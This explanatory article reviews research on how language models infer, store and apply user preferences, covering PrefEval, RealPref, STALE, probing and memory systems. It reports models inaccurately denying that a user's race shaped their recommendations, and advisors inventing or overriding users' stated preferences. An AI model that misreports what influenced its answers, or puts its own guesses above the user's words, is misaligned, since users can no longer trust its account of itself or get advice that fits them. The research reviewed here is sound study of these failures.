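GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes per user after the first round and 125 after the eighth. Nine of the 12 models added attributes at a nearly constant rate, between 5 and 15 per round. The five models whose lists grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries from one round to the next. GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-8B dropped 70% to 82% each time, which suggests they were mostly rewriting their lists rather than updating them.

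Removing an inference doesn't by itself show that a model was correcting a mistake. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model retracted an inference because a later message contradicted it. In their example, GPT-5.5 recorded in round 2 that a user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept that note even after the user described, in round 7, visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

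The pilot instructed models not to remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicted them. The notes also had set fields for personality traits, demographics and predictions, which encourage speculation. Together these could account for much of the growth, so the figure of 125 doesn't mean much by itself. But neither justifies keeping a contradicted entry, because the instructions allowed models to remove it.

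But the urban professional isn't a clear example of a contradiction. The user could have been to big cities for work, so a model that followed its instructions literally had some reason to keep the note. With only two users and eight rounds, there also can't have been many contradictions. The pilot gives reason to worry that models ignore incidental evidence against their guesses, but it doesn't establish what they would do if a user said plainly, "I don't live in a city."

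Deployed systems may also store less speculation than the pilot suggests. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) analyzed the memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users and found that an average of 84% of entries shared some wording with the user's own messages. Most of the others appeared to be summaries or logical inferences. This suggests that most notes draw on what users said, but shared wording doesn't guarantee that a whole note is accurate. If Ruth's bank stored "retired and cautious with money", the note would share wording with her message even though she only said she was retired.

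Users can deliberately correct only the guesses they know about, and in ordinary use they rarely see what a model has concluded about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each one. They showed 18 regular users 215 inferences about themselves. The participants were more curious than upset, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, in some cases because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Some wanted such inferences corrected or removed. The inferences came from the tool, and ChatGPT had not necessarily acted on them.

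### When hints compete with what the user said

MirageBench mostly tests what a model does when the user hasn't mentioned something. To test whether context can override a user's words, researchers need a user who states a fact and then gives hints that suggest otherwise. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) ran this kind of test in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using traits such as gender and race.

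The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. In the ones relevant here, a simulated user opens by stating a trait, such as "Hello, I am a man", and then asks six questions about things that people associate with a different group. He might say he is really into clothing design and ask for recommendations. They collected 404 such foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, mostly from social science articles. For comparison, other simulated users state the same trait but ask about neutral things such as bread or watching movies.

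The conversations used three small open models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The investment advisor that Takayanagi and colleagues tested also used Llama 3.1 8B.

A model's answers may not reveal what it has assumed about a user, so the researchers also used probes to examine its internal state. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those numbers. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible label, with separate weights for each label, and picks the label with the highest sum. If a probe can reliably predict from the numbers whether a user is a man or a woman, the model's internal state contains that information.

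Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their gender probes on 882 short introductions, some stating a gender and some not. They followed each introduction with the words "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the model's internal activations at that point. In the later layers, the probes identified the stated gender correctly every time. They then inserted the same words at later points in the full conversations to see whether the probes' prediction had changed.

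With neutral topics, it mostly hadn't. After six questions, the Gemma probe still gave the stated gender for 98.9% of women and 99.8% of men, and the Llama probe did so for just over 90% of each. Stereotyped topics changed this considerably:

| User's stated gender | Topics associated with | Gemma: stated gender | Gemma: stereotyped gender | Llama: stated gender | Llama: stereotyped gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
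| Woman | Men | 69.0% | 29.4% | 55.0% | 38.6% |
| Man | Women | 55.8% | 41.4% | 60.6% | 28.6% |
| Non-binary | Women | 37.1% | 59.8% | 89.3% | 1.0% |
| Non-binary | Men | 27.4% | 56.4% | 77.2% | 19.5% |

When a user said he was a man, never retracted it, and talked about stereotypically female interests, the probe read Gemma's internal state as female 41.4% of the time. For non-binary users, it predicted the stereotyped gender more often than the stated one. Gemma showed a similar pattern for race. When users said they were Black and then discussed things associated with Hispanic people, the probe predicted "Hispanic" 74.2% of the time and "Black" 23.9%. For Llama, the probe mostly predicted the stated race, except for white users.

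OLMo's results are harder to interpret. Its probe gave the stated gender for only about 9% of women even when the topics were neutral, so stereotyped topics had little room to lower that figure. Either OLMo doesn't retain the introduction, or a probe trained on short introductions doesn't work well on OLMo's longer conversations. The second possibility is also a reason for some caution about the other two models' results.

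These shifts also appeared in the models' answers, but much less often. The researchers used prompts that depend on the user's gender without stating it, such as a request for a social media bio with pronouns. When women had discussed stereotypically male topics, 7.8% of Gemma's answers mentioned only the male gender, compared with none when the topics were neutral. For non-binary users who had discussed stereotypically female topics, the share of answers that mentioned only the female gender rose from 13.5% to 26.3%.

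When the user asked directly, "What is my gender?", none of the three models gave the gender that the stereotypes suggested. Gemma usually avoided the question. Llama gave women the right answer 97.6% of the time after stereotypically male topics, even though the probe classified the user as female from Llama's internal state only 55.0% of the time. So the stated fact was still available to Llama when a question called for it, but it competed with the stereotyped hints the rest of the time.

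MirageBench found the same gap between what a model says when asked and what it does, and this is probably the most useful lesson here for LLM advisors. If Ruth asks the bank's chatbot to repeat her goal, it may correctly answer "income" and still recommend a fund that suits someone else. The analogy is limited because Ruth's wish for income is a preference and gender is not. A probe can also detect information that has no effect on the answer, which may be why its readings changed so much more than the replies did. The models were also small ones from 2024, tested on templates with six stereotyped questions in a row.

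Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to try to fix the problem, through a technique called steering. A probe's weights for "man" mark a direction in the model's internal numbers, and adding a multiple of those weights at ten layers pushes the model toward treating the user as a man. For men who had discussed stereotypically female topics, steering raised the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only the male gender from 46.4% to 81.4% and eliminated those that mentioned only the female gender.

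Steering worked less evenly elsewhere. The researchers also measured which group the model gave the highest probability when completing the sentence about the user's trait. They report that the stated group came first in more than 77% of conversations after steering, but their detailed results include lower figures, such as 53% and 55% for non-binary users with Llama. Llama's indirect answers to non-binary users got worse, with the share that mentioned only the stated gender falling from about 69% to 62%. If the steering is too strong, the model's writing breaks down.

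Steering also requires knowing the right answer in advance. When users hadn't stated a trait, steering the models toward "no information" generally failed to stop stereotyped answers. To use steering, an advisor would need access to the model's internals, a probe for each kind of preference and a reliable way to recognize which statement to protect.

### From assumptions about people to advice

Models infer preferences from traits such as gender and race, which affects their advice. This can happen even when they have the trait right. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 answers from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?". In one question, a user feels drained after work and wonders whether to join colleagues for drinks. When users said they were autistic, the models were more likely to recommend avoiding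 social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships.

To check whether this came from stereotypes, Wohn and colleagues also had users state the stereotyped trait or its opposite. They could then see whether mentioning autism moved the advice in the same direction as saying, for instance, "I have poor social skills". They also interviewed 11 autistic people about the results. Some found the cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilizing. A user who mentions autism may want the advisor to take it into account, but doesn't necessarily want to stay home.

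A user's political opinions can similarly affect answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, and then asked eight questions about other subjects. The answers tended to match the party that the opinions suggested, with more about the economy and local matters for the Republican opinions and more about democracy and global matters for the Democratic ones. This happened whether the opinions came from ChatGPT's memory or from the settings page where users describe themselves. Because they asked so few questions and compared the answers mainly by reading them, the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

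Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) ran the larger study of recommendations, *Stereotype or Personalization?*, which concerns race. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, asking for universities or for neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, by mentioning something associated with a racial group or by writing in a dialect. The rest gave no sign of it. The researchers used official statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places.

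For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, stating their race raised that share a lot. Mentioning something associated with their group raised it less but still consistently, and dialect alone had little effect. Recommendations for white users hardly changed, because the models' default suggestions already resembled them.

Some of this may not be a mistake. A user who asks a model to keep their race in mind may be glad to see historically Black colleges on the list, but someone who merely mentions a volunteer job hasn't asked the model to consider race. Kantharuban and colleagues also found that the models justified their choices differently even when only the dialect varied and every user gave the same transportation constraints. The models mentioned subways and buses more often to Black users, bike lanes more often to Hispanic users and access by car more often to Asian users. Users had stated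 their constraints, and the models added preferences that nobody had expressed.

The researchers then asked each model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When a user had only hinted at their race, the models said yes at most 7.7% of the time. Yet the recommendations usually leaned toward the user's race even when the model denied it. For example, the neighborhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended to Black users averaged 17.1% Black residents when the model denied the influence and 36.5% when it admitted it, compared with 12.5% when the user gave no sign of race.

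The gap wasn't always there. GPT-4o mini recommended universities with virtually the same share of Black students in the first two cases, so its denials may have been accurate. The figures are also averages, so they can't show whether any single denial was false. Still, a model generates new text when it answers such a question, and that text isn't a record of what shaped the earlier reply. If Ruth asked her advisor whether it had assumed anything about her because she is retired, a "no" wouldn't show that it hadn't.

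## How well do models keep to a stated preference as a conversation goes on?

Models often stop applying a stated preference after a few exchanges about other things, even though the user's words are still in the context and nothing has contradicted them. For PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024. Six of these models gave an acceptable answer 62% to 80% of the time when the question came straight after the preference, but only 10% to 17% of the time when ten unrelated exchanges came in between. Some newer models do better, but GPT-5 still did worse as conversations grew longer.

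In most PrefEval failures, the model gave the answer it would have given anyone, rather than hallucinating a preference. Hallucinated preferences were rare at first but became much more common when the researchers prompted the models to consider what the user wanted.

### The PrefEval test

PrefEval contains 3,000 tests, built from 1,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics such as diet, hotels and work style. It pairs each preference with a question and presents the preference in three forms: a plain statement, a choice among options, and a passing remark in a conversation about something else.

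In most of the experiments, the user states a preference at the start of the conversation and asks the question at the end. In between, the researchers inserted up to 300 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and 25 language models. At most, this added about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A reply counts as correct if an LLM judge finds none of PrefEval's four errors in it. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand and found 5% of them wrong.

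They also chose difficult questions, favoring those that five models usually answered in a way that violated the preference when they hadn't seen it. For example, a user who refuses to use ride-sharing services asks how to get around Chicago. A model that had never seen the preference would probably score near zero, so a score that low doesn't mean that a model considered the preference and rejected it.

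PrefEval's long conversations are a slightly unfair test because their filler comes from many different people. The "user" keeps changing interests, so a model has some reason to treat the last question as unrelated to the preference stated at the start. Real customers are more consistent, and they would also expect a model to take a severe allergy into account whatever else they had talked about.

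### Why a reminder helps so much

Zhao and colleagues compared unprompted answers with four kinds of help:

- A reminder, placed after the question, asks the model to consider the earlier discussion and give an answer consistent with "my preference".
- Retrieval puts the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question into the prompt.
- With self-criticism, the model drafts an answer, checks it against the user's preferences and rewrites it.
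- Worked examples show the model five good answers to other users, each of which reasons from a preference to a recommendation.

These are the results for two of the models on plainly stated preferences, averaged over all 20 topics:

| Help given | Claude 3 Sonnet, 10 exchanges | 70 exchanges | 300 exchanges | Claude 3 Haiku, 10 exchanges | 70 exchanges | 300 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
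| None | 13% | 8% | 8% | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Reminder | 99% | 87% | 55% | 92% | 48% | 32% |
| Retrieval | 92% | 78% | 70% | 85% | 63% | 51% |
| Self-criticism | 93% | 63% | 22% | 91% | 40% | 19% |
| Worked examples | 79% | 34% | 26% | 77% | 34% | 30% |

Without help, most of the decline happened early. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate of following the stated preference dropped from 80% to 18% once the conversation reached five turns, or about 1,000 tokens. The model can read a hundred times that much text, so the length of the conversation can't be the main problem.

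The reminder tells the model only that the user has stated a preference, not what it is. At ten exchanges, it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 13% to 99%, so the model could find and apply the preference but rarely did so unprompted. The other models also improved with a reminder at this distance, though Llama 3 70B reached only 46%.

A preference becomes hard to find when many exchanges separate it from the question. At 300 exchanges, Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 55% with the reminder but 70% with retrieval, which can bring the user's words back next to the question. Retrieving ten exchanges instead of five found the preference more often but didn't improve the answers, perhaps because the extra exchanges distracted the model.

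Retrieval worked less well for preferences that users mentioned in passing, which a similarity search can easily miss. At ten exchanges, Claude 3 Sonnet with retrieval scored 92% on plain statements and 80% on passing remarks, whereas with a reminder it scored over 90% on both. At 70 exchanges, its accuracy with a reminder fell to 87% on plain statements and 66% on passing remarks.

The study's most quoted claim is that accuracy falls below 10% after ten exchanges in most models. That is true of the two less direct forms of preference, but for plain statements five of the six models averaged between 12% and 17%. The claim also fits the questions about restaurants, which were harder than average and which the researchers used to test several stronger models:

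| Model | 10 exchanges | 300 exchanges | 10 exchanges, with reminder | 300 exchanges, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Judging from the published fractions, this topic has 56 questions, so a score of 0.07 means four correct answers, and the differences between the lowest scores are meaningless. o1-preview did much better, by too wide a margin to be chance. It reasons at length before it answers, which gives it an opportunity to take the preference into account. With a reminder, its score did not fall between 10 and 300 exchanges. Its successor o3, from April 2025, scored 0.71 on the same questions after ten exchanges without a reminder, but after 300 it scored 0.05 without a reminder and 0.43 with one. Reasoning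 helps, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use a preference stated much earlier.

A stronger model isn't always better at keeping to a stated preference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.45 with a reminder, while the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 0.96 on the same topic.

Accuracy also varied a lot between topics. At ten exchanges without help, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 37% on educational resources and under 4% on diet. The gap probably reflects how often a generic answer happens to suit the user, rather than a difference in how the model treats the topics. Some low-scoring topics are ones where mistakes are dangerous. In one example, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants, and a typical list could put that person in the hospital. Even with a reminder, Claude 3 Sonnet got only 46% of the diet questions right after 300 exchanges.

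### When prompting makes models invent preferences

PrefEval comes closest to counting preference hallucinations directly, because they are one of its four error types. Zhao and colleagues plotted the number of errors of each type for conversations of up to about 150 exchanges. Without prompting, nearly all failures were of the "unaware" type, which reached 800 or more on about 1,000 questions, while preference hallucinations reached only about 20. By this measure, at most about 2% of unprompted replies attributed a false preference to the user and acted on it.

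Prompting sharply reduced unaware violations but increased hallucinations. In the same charts, hallucinations reach about 125 with self-criticism and about 300 with worked examples. These are rough readings for the worst models and distances, but the change is far too big to be a chart-reading error. Reminders also increased hallucinations. At ten exchanges, Claude 3 Sonnet was 99% accurate with a reminder, so few hallucinations were possible, but they became more common as conversations grew longer.

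A likely reason is that the prompt assumes the user stated a preference. If a bank's software includes an instruction to respect what Ruth said she wanted, and the advisor can't find her sentence about income, it can ignore the instruction, respond that it doesn't have her preference, or make up a plausible one. Claude 3 Sonnet often responded that it didn't have the preference and declined to answer, which PrefEval counts as unhelpful. Other models more often made one up.

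Self-criticism has the same problem, because it only helps if the model checks its answer against the right preference. In a multiple-choice version of the test, when a model failed to find the preference while reviewing its first answer, it tended to make one up and switch to a different option at random. For some models, this made self-criticism worse than no help.

The worked examples may also have caused hallucinations by describing several other users, including a vegan and someone with a phobia of insects. The prompt tells the model not to use their preferences, but this gives the model one more instruction to follow, and the examples are much closer to the question than the user's real preference is.

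Part of the increase may come from how PrefEval detects hallucinations. A prompt about preferences makes models mention them, so the judge may have labeled some errors as hallucinations that it would otherwise have labeled "unaware". This can't explain the whole increase, because a generic answer usually isn't based on a particular false preference.

Retrieval did better, reducing the share of hallucinations for Mistral 8x7B. Zhao and colleagues describe it as particularly effective against hallucinations in longer conversations. This makes sense if models invent preferences mostly when they can't find the real one. In long conversations, it is therefore riskier to tell an advisor only to honor the user's wishes than to also include the user's own words.

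### Training a model to do it unprompted

Since a reminder works so well over short gaps, Zhao and colleagues used it to produce training data. They took the replies that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave with a reminder and no gap. They then trained the same model to give those replies without the reminder, after up to ten unrelated exchanges. They trained it on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest.

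On topics it hadn't seen in training, the trained model followed preferences better than the original did with any of the four kinds of help, so it seems to have learned a general habit of using what the user said. In tests on conversations of 70 exchanges, training with ten exchanges in the gap worked much better than training with fewer.

The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The share of attention on the user's preference rose by an average of 2.5 percentage points across 100 test cases. In one example, it rose from 4.0% to 6.1%. The shift is modest in absolute terms but large for a single sentence. It doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the better answers, but it is what one would expect if the model had previously given the sentence too little attention.

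### Users who contradict themselves

Takayanagi and colleagues judged that their LLM financial advisor overrode investors more often when the investors were unsure or contradicted themselves. PrefEval's results seem to show the opposite.

On five topics, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models followed a user's preference in a conversation of 100 exchanges. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet did so most often when the user had earlier stated a conflicting preference, less often when the earlier preference didn't conflict, and least often when there was no earlier preference. In a related test, Claude 3 Sonnet, given a reminder, kept to a user's first preference more often as the user stated more preferences on other topics, up to 20 in all. The researchers suspect that a series of preferences encourages the model to treat them all as constraints on its answer.

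Both findings could be right, because the models faced different obstacles. In a conversation of 100 exchanges, the main risk is that the model overlooks the preference. A second remark on the same subject, even a contradictory one, is another cue that the user has a preference about hotels, for example. In a short interview about investments, the advisor has just asked the question, so it is unlikely to overlook the subject, and a contradiction only makes it harder to determine which answer to record.

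The two studies also involved different kinds of contradiction. PrefEval's users make two clear statements that conflict, and the later one is correct by design. The financial study's investor contradicted themselves because they didn't realize that consumer discretionary stocks are cyclical. They hadn't changed their mind, so following the later remark would have been no better than following the earlier one.

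The financial study's example of preference hallucination is harder to reconcile with PrefEval. The advisor in that example follows an earlier, vague remark over the investor's clear request for aggressive growth, but PrefEval suggests that an earlier conflicting remark should have made the model more likely to follow the later request. That improvement started from a low base, though, and even with the conflicting remark, the two Claude models followed the later preference less than half the time. Their accuracy also doesn't show whether, in the other cases, they followed the earlier preference, which would be context overriding the user's latest words, or ignored both. Sorting those failures by type would be an easy way to test the financial study's claim.

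### When a request arrives in pieces

PrefEval's users usually state their preference in full before they ask for anything, but people often ask first and add details as they think of them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated this by splitting instructions that models normally receive in one message into several messages. They tested 15 models on six generation tasks, such as writing code. All the leading models they tested did worse when the instructions were split, with an average drop of 39%.

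Models tend to fill in missing details with assumptions early in a conversation, produce an answer, and then build on that answer even when the user supplies the real details. Laban and Hayashi found that once a model goes wrong, it doesn't recover.

Suppose Ruth had asked where to put $20,000 before mentioning that she wanted income. The advisor might recommend the growth fund. When she brings up income two messages later, it might still recommend the fund and suggest selling a few shares each year. Its first answer is now part of the context, where it competes with what she has just said.

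The models kept most of their ability but became much less reliable. The blogger finisky, in *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, reports that the drop consists of a 15% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. Aptitude here is how well a model does in its better attempts, and unreliability is the gap between its better and worse ones. A model may therefore answer perfectly on one attempt at a conversation and fail badly on another, which someone who tests an advisor on each conversation only once could easily miss.

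The experiment shows that a model's early guess can persist after it receives information that should have replaced it. The "urban professional lifestyle" note in MirageBench's memory pilot may be another case of this. The experiment's tasks don't measure preference hallucination, though, because the missing details were mostly task requirements, and a model could fail without assuming anything about what the user wanted.

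Later work supports the idea that models already have the ability. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misinterpret what users mean rather than lack capability, and they report that a method aimed at this problem significantly reduced the drop in performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a training method much like the one in PrefEval. One copy of a model sees all the information in a single message, while another gets it in pieces and learns to match the first copy's answers. After training, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

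Chen and colleagues didn't need a stronger model as a teacher, and they note that none was available, because even frontier models had the same weakness. They wrote this in May 2026, a year after the original experiment, so better models alone hadn't solved the problem by then.

### Newer models and longer histories

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, the most useful recent successor to PrefEval. It is built to resemble a long relationship between one user and an assistant. It has 100 invented users, each with a biography, life events and ten preferences that come up in conversation. The histories run from 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. They still contain unrelated filler, but the user also talks about events that form a consistent life, such as graduating and changing jobs.

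RealPref's users express each preference in four ways. For example, a woman who hates the gym and likes dancing can say so directly or mention it during a longer conversation. She can also hint at it by wondering how anyone drags themselves onto a treadmill every day. In the least direct version, she reveals it over three conversations, saying first that she is willing to try the gym, then that she can't stick to it, and finally that she has joined a dance class and feels great.

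Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 (August 2025) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026). An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it recognized the preference, gave advice that fitted it and was useful. On 100 replies, the judge's scores correlated closely with human graders' scores (0.88).

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were clearly better than the other models at writing answers that suited the user, but their scores fell at every step as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell again when the researchers kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved much of the filler to the end, which put more text between the user's preferences and the question. So the distance since the user last said something relevant affects scores separately from the total length of the history.

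Models also scored lower when a user mentioned a preference during a longer conversation than when the user stated it directly, and lower still when the user only hinted at it. The first drop matters most for advisors. The user has put the preference into words in both cases, but the model gives it less weight because it came up in passing.

Several weaker models showed no reliable decline between some of these conditions, but this isn't a sign of robustness. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models weren't using the preferences much in the first place, so making the preferences harder to find changed little.

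Prompting still helped the newer models. With 142,000 tokens of history, the GPT-5 models improved by similar amounts whether they were given a reminder, worked examples or retrieval. The reminder added the fewest tokens, about 35 in a prompt of 147,000. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval worked best, as it had for the older models in shorter conversations.

A small additional test replaced retrieval with Mem0, a memory system that extracts and consolidates important information from conversations. Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model, recognized directly stated preferences about equally well with either system. For preferences that emerged over several conversations, it scored 4.29 out of 5 with Mem0 and 3.70 with retrieval. A search for similar passages can find a single sentence, but it is less suited to combining clues from different conversations, such as a failed gym routine and a happy evening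 of dancing.

RealPref also casts doubt on some of PrefEval's more encouraging results. In PrefEval's multiple-choice version, the six main models picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time at ten exchanges without help, far above their scores for written answers. But one option fits the preference and the other three violate it, so these scores may partly reflect an ability to pick the option that differs from the rest, rather than to recognize preferences. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite similar questions with no conversation, it got 56% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

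One version of the benchmark offers a single option and asks whether it would suit the user. With no conversation to go on, Gemini's accuracy fell to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a repeated test on part of the benchmark, with 37,000 tokens of history and the least direct form of preference, GPT-5 mini got 81.5% of these questions right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%. The preferences were clear enough to work out. People shown only the relevant conversations chose the right option at least 96% of the time, and Gemini reached that level or fell short by a fraction of a point.

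These scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026, which are newer than GPT-5, would do. RealPref also can't show how often the models it tested hallucinated a preference, because a reply that mentions a preference gets 2 out of 5 for recognition whether it describes the preference incompletely or incorrectly. An advisor that leaves out half of what Ruth said would get the same score as one that tells her she wants growth.

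One part of RealPref rewards behavior that could lead to hallucinations. Each user has three other preferences that never come up in conversation, and models earn points for inferring them. For example, one woman likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional makeup, and the model is expected to conclude that she dislikes formulaic blockbuster films. The researchers asked for inferences that follow from the user's own reasons and tried to exclude stereotypes. But plenty of people with adventurous tastes in food enjoy blockbusters, and an advisor that learned to make such inferences confidently would do well on RealPref but badly on a test of over-inference like MirageBench.

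## What happens when stored memories pull against the current request?

Memory can fix some of the forgetting that PrefEval measured, because it gives the model a preference again long after the user mentioned it. But it can also bring back a preference that is outdated, irrelevant to the request or someone else's.

Google acknowledged faults of this kind in January 2026, when it released a test version of Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google data. Venkatachary (2026) gives examples in *Building Personal Intelligence*. Gemini may plan an entire trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user loves them. It may suggest more heavy metal concerts after finding a ticket receipt in a user's inbox, although the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. It may also recommend a steakhouse a week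 after a user said, "I don't usually eat steak."

Only the steakhouse suggestion overrides something the user said. The coffee lover does like coffee shops, so that itinerary is over-personalization. The concert suggestions are over-inference, since a receipt shows what someone bought, not what they enjoy.

These are a developer's examples, and Google doesn't report how common such errors are. They suggest that the problem has several sources, because the errors involving a correct note about coffee, a wrong guess about music and a missed correction about steak occur at different points.

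### How a memory reaches a reply

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory systems usually work. The system extracts notes from past conversations, stores them, retrieves the ones related to a new request and inserts them into the context. An old or guessed preference can gain an advantage over the user's current one at every step.

When the system chooses what to keep in a note, it can lose the source of the information. "Bought two tickets to a metal concert" may become "likes heavy metal", which then looks like something the user said. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant with rules against this. The assistant adds an inferred preference only when evidence from several conversations agrees, and it can't automatically restore one the user has rejected. It also ranks stated preferences above inferred ones, and the current request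 above anything in storage. These rules are sensible, but ranking stated preferences above inferred ones works only if each note records whether the user stated the preference or the system inferred it.

Using a language model to write the notes can make outdated memories more harmful. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), researchers planted outdated records in the material that several memory systems read. When one system extracted its notes with fixed text patterns, the outdated records did little harm, at most 0.05 on the study's scale. The harm rose to 0.20 when a language model extracted the notes instead, because the model extracted records that the patterns had excluded. The 0.20 figure wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only suggestive.

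Storage is a problem because adding a note is easier than working out which older notes it replaces. Ruth's file could easily end up with both "wants growth" and "wants income". *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in LightMem, a memory system for AI agents. When new information made an old entry untrue, LightMem had the old entry among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. The models in the MirageBench pilot had much the same weakness, since they kept their guesses about users whatever came later.

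The system then has to choose which notes to retrieve and leave out many others. Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but Venkatachary points out that a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Many systems choose notes by their similarity to the request, which doesn't indicate whether a note is still true, so Ruth's old note about growth could easily rank above her newer remark that she has retired.

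When a question asked about an outdated fact, LightMem's searches returned the old entry first 88.2% of the time and the new one first 5.2% of the time, even though the new entry was in the top 20 in 77.5% of searches. Some of this gap was inevitable because the question named the old fact. With everyday requests that mentioned neither version, the old entry came first 25.5% of the time and the new one 20.2%.

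Similarity search also tends to return notes even when none are relevant. *OP-Bench* includes a user who often talks about cooking and asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. On unrelated questions like this, the memory systems still retrieved many notes, most of them with little similarity to the question.

Finally, the system inserts the notes into the context with some introductory text. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a template based on OpenAI's September 2025 template. It describes the notes as inferred from past conversations, but also as "factual and contextual knowledge about the user" that should influence the response. Any guess in the notes therefore reaches the model labeled as factual.

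How recent a stored memory looks also affects whether a model follows it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and a stored note that put it in Room A. The three larger models almost never followed a plain outdated note. But when the researchers made the note look more recent and otherwise more plausible, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed it every time, and the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

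The date had an effect as soon as the note was dated just one day later than the calendar entry. The larger models could read the dates correctly, and preferring the newer of two entries is reasonable. The real mistake would be the wrong date on the note, which a memory system might introduce by updating the date whenever it reworded the text. The experiment shows an outdated memory overriding current evidence, but that evidence came from a calendar and concerned facts such as room numbers, so the experiment doesn't show a memory overriding what the user said.

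### When a user's circumstances have changed

STALE, a benchmark by Chao and colleagues, uses 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions to test whether a model detects that stored information about a user is no longer true. In one scenario, a user who cycles to work every day asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant shouldn't recommend a bike route that week.

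All the conflicts in STALE are implicit like this one. The user never corrects the old information, so the benchmark measures the use of stale memories, not how often models override an explicit statement. Half the scenarios concern one fact, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one part of the user's life affects another. STALE places both conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens about other things.

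They asked three questions about each scenario, each in a separate session:

- A direct question asks whether the old information still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- A loaded question takes the old information for granted, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request mentions neither the old information nor the new, for example by asking for a commuting plan for the week.

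The table gives the share of acceptable answers, averaged over the two kinds of scenario:

| Model | Direct question | Loaded question | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
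| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.8% | 0.8% | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Adding a memory system to GPT-4o mini didn't reliably help. LightMem raised its overall score to 17.8%, but the other four existing systems that Chao and colleagues tried scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below the model on its own. (Their own prototype, CUPMem, did much better by resolving conflicts as new information arrived.)

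The loaded questions produced the lowest scores but are also the hardest to interpret. If a user says they ride every day, the assistant has fairly good reason to believe them, since the latest message is normally the best evidence and the leg may have healed. A careful assistant would check, but one that goes along with the request is deferring to the user's current words, which is close to the opposite of letting memory override them.

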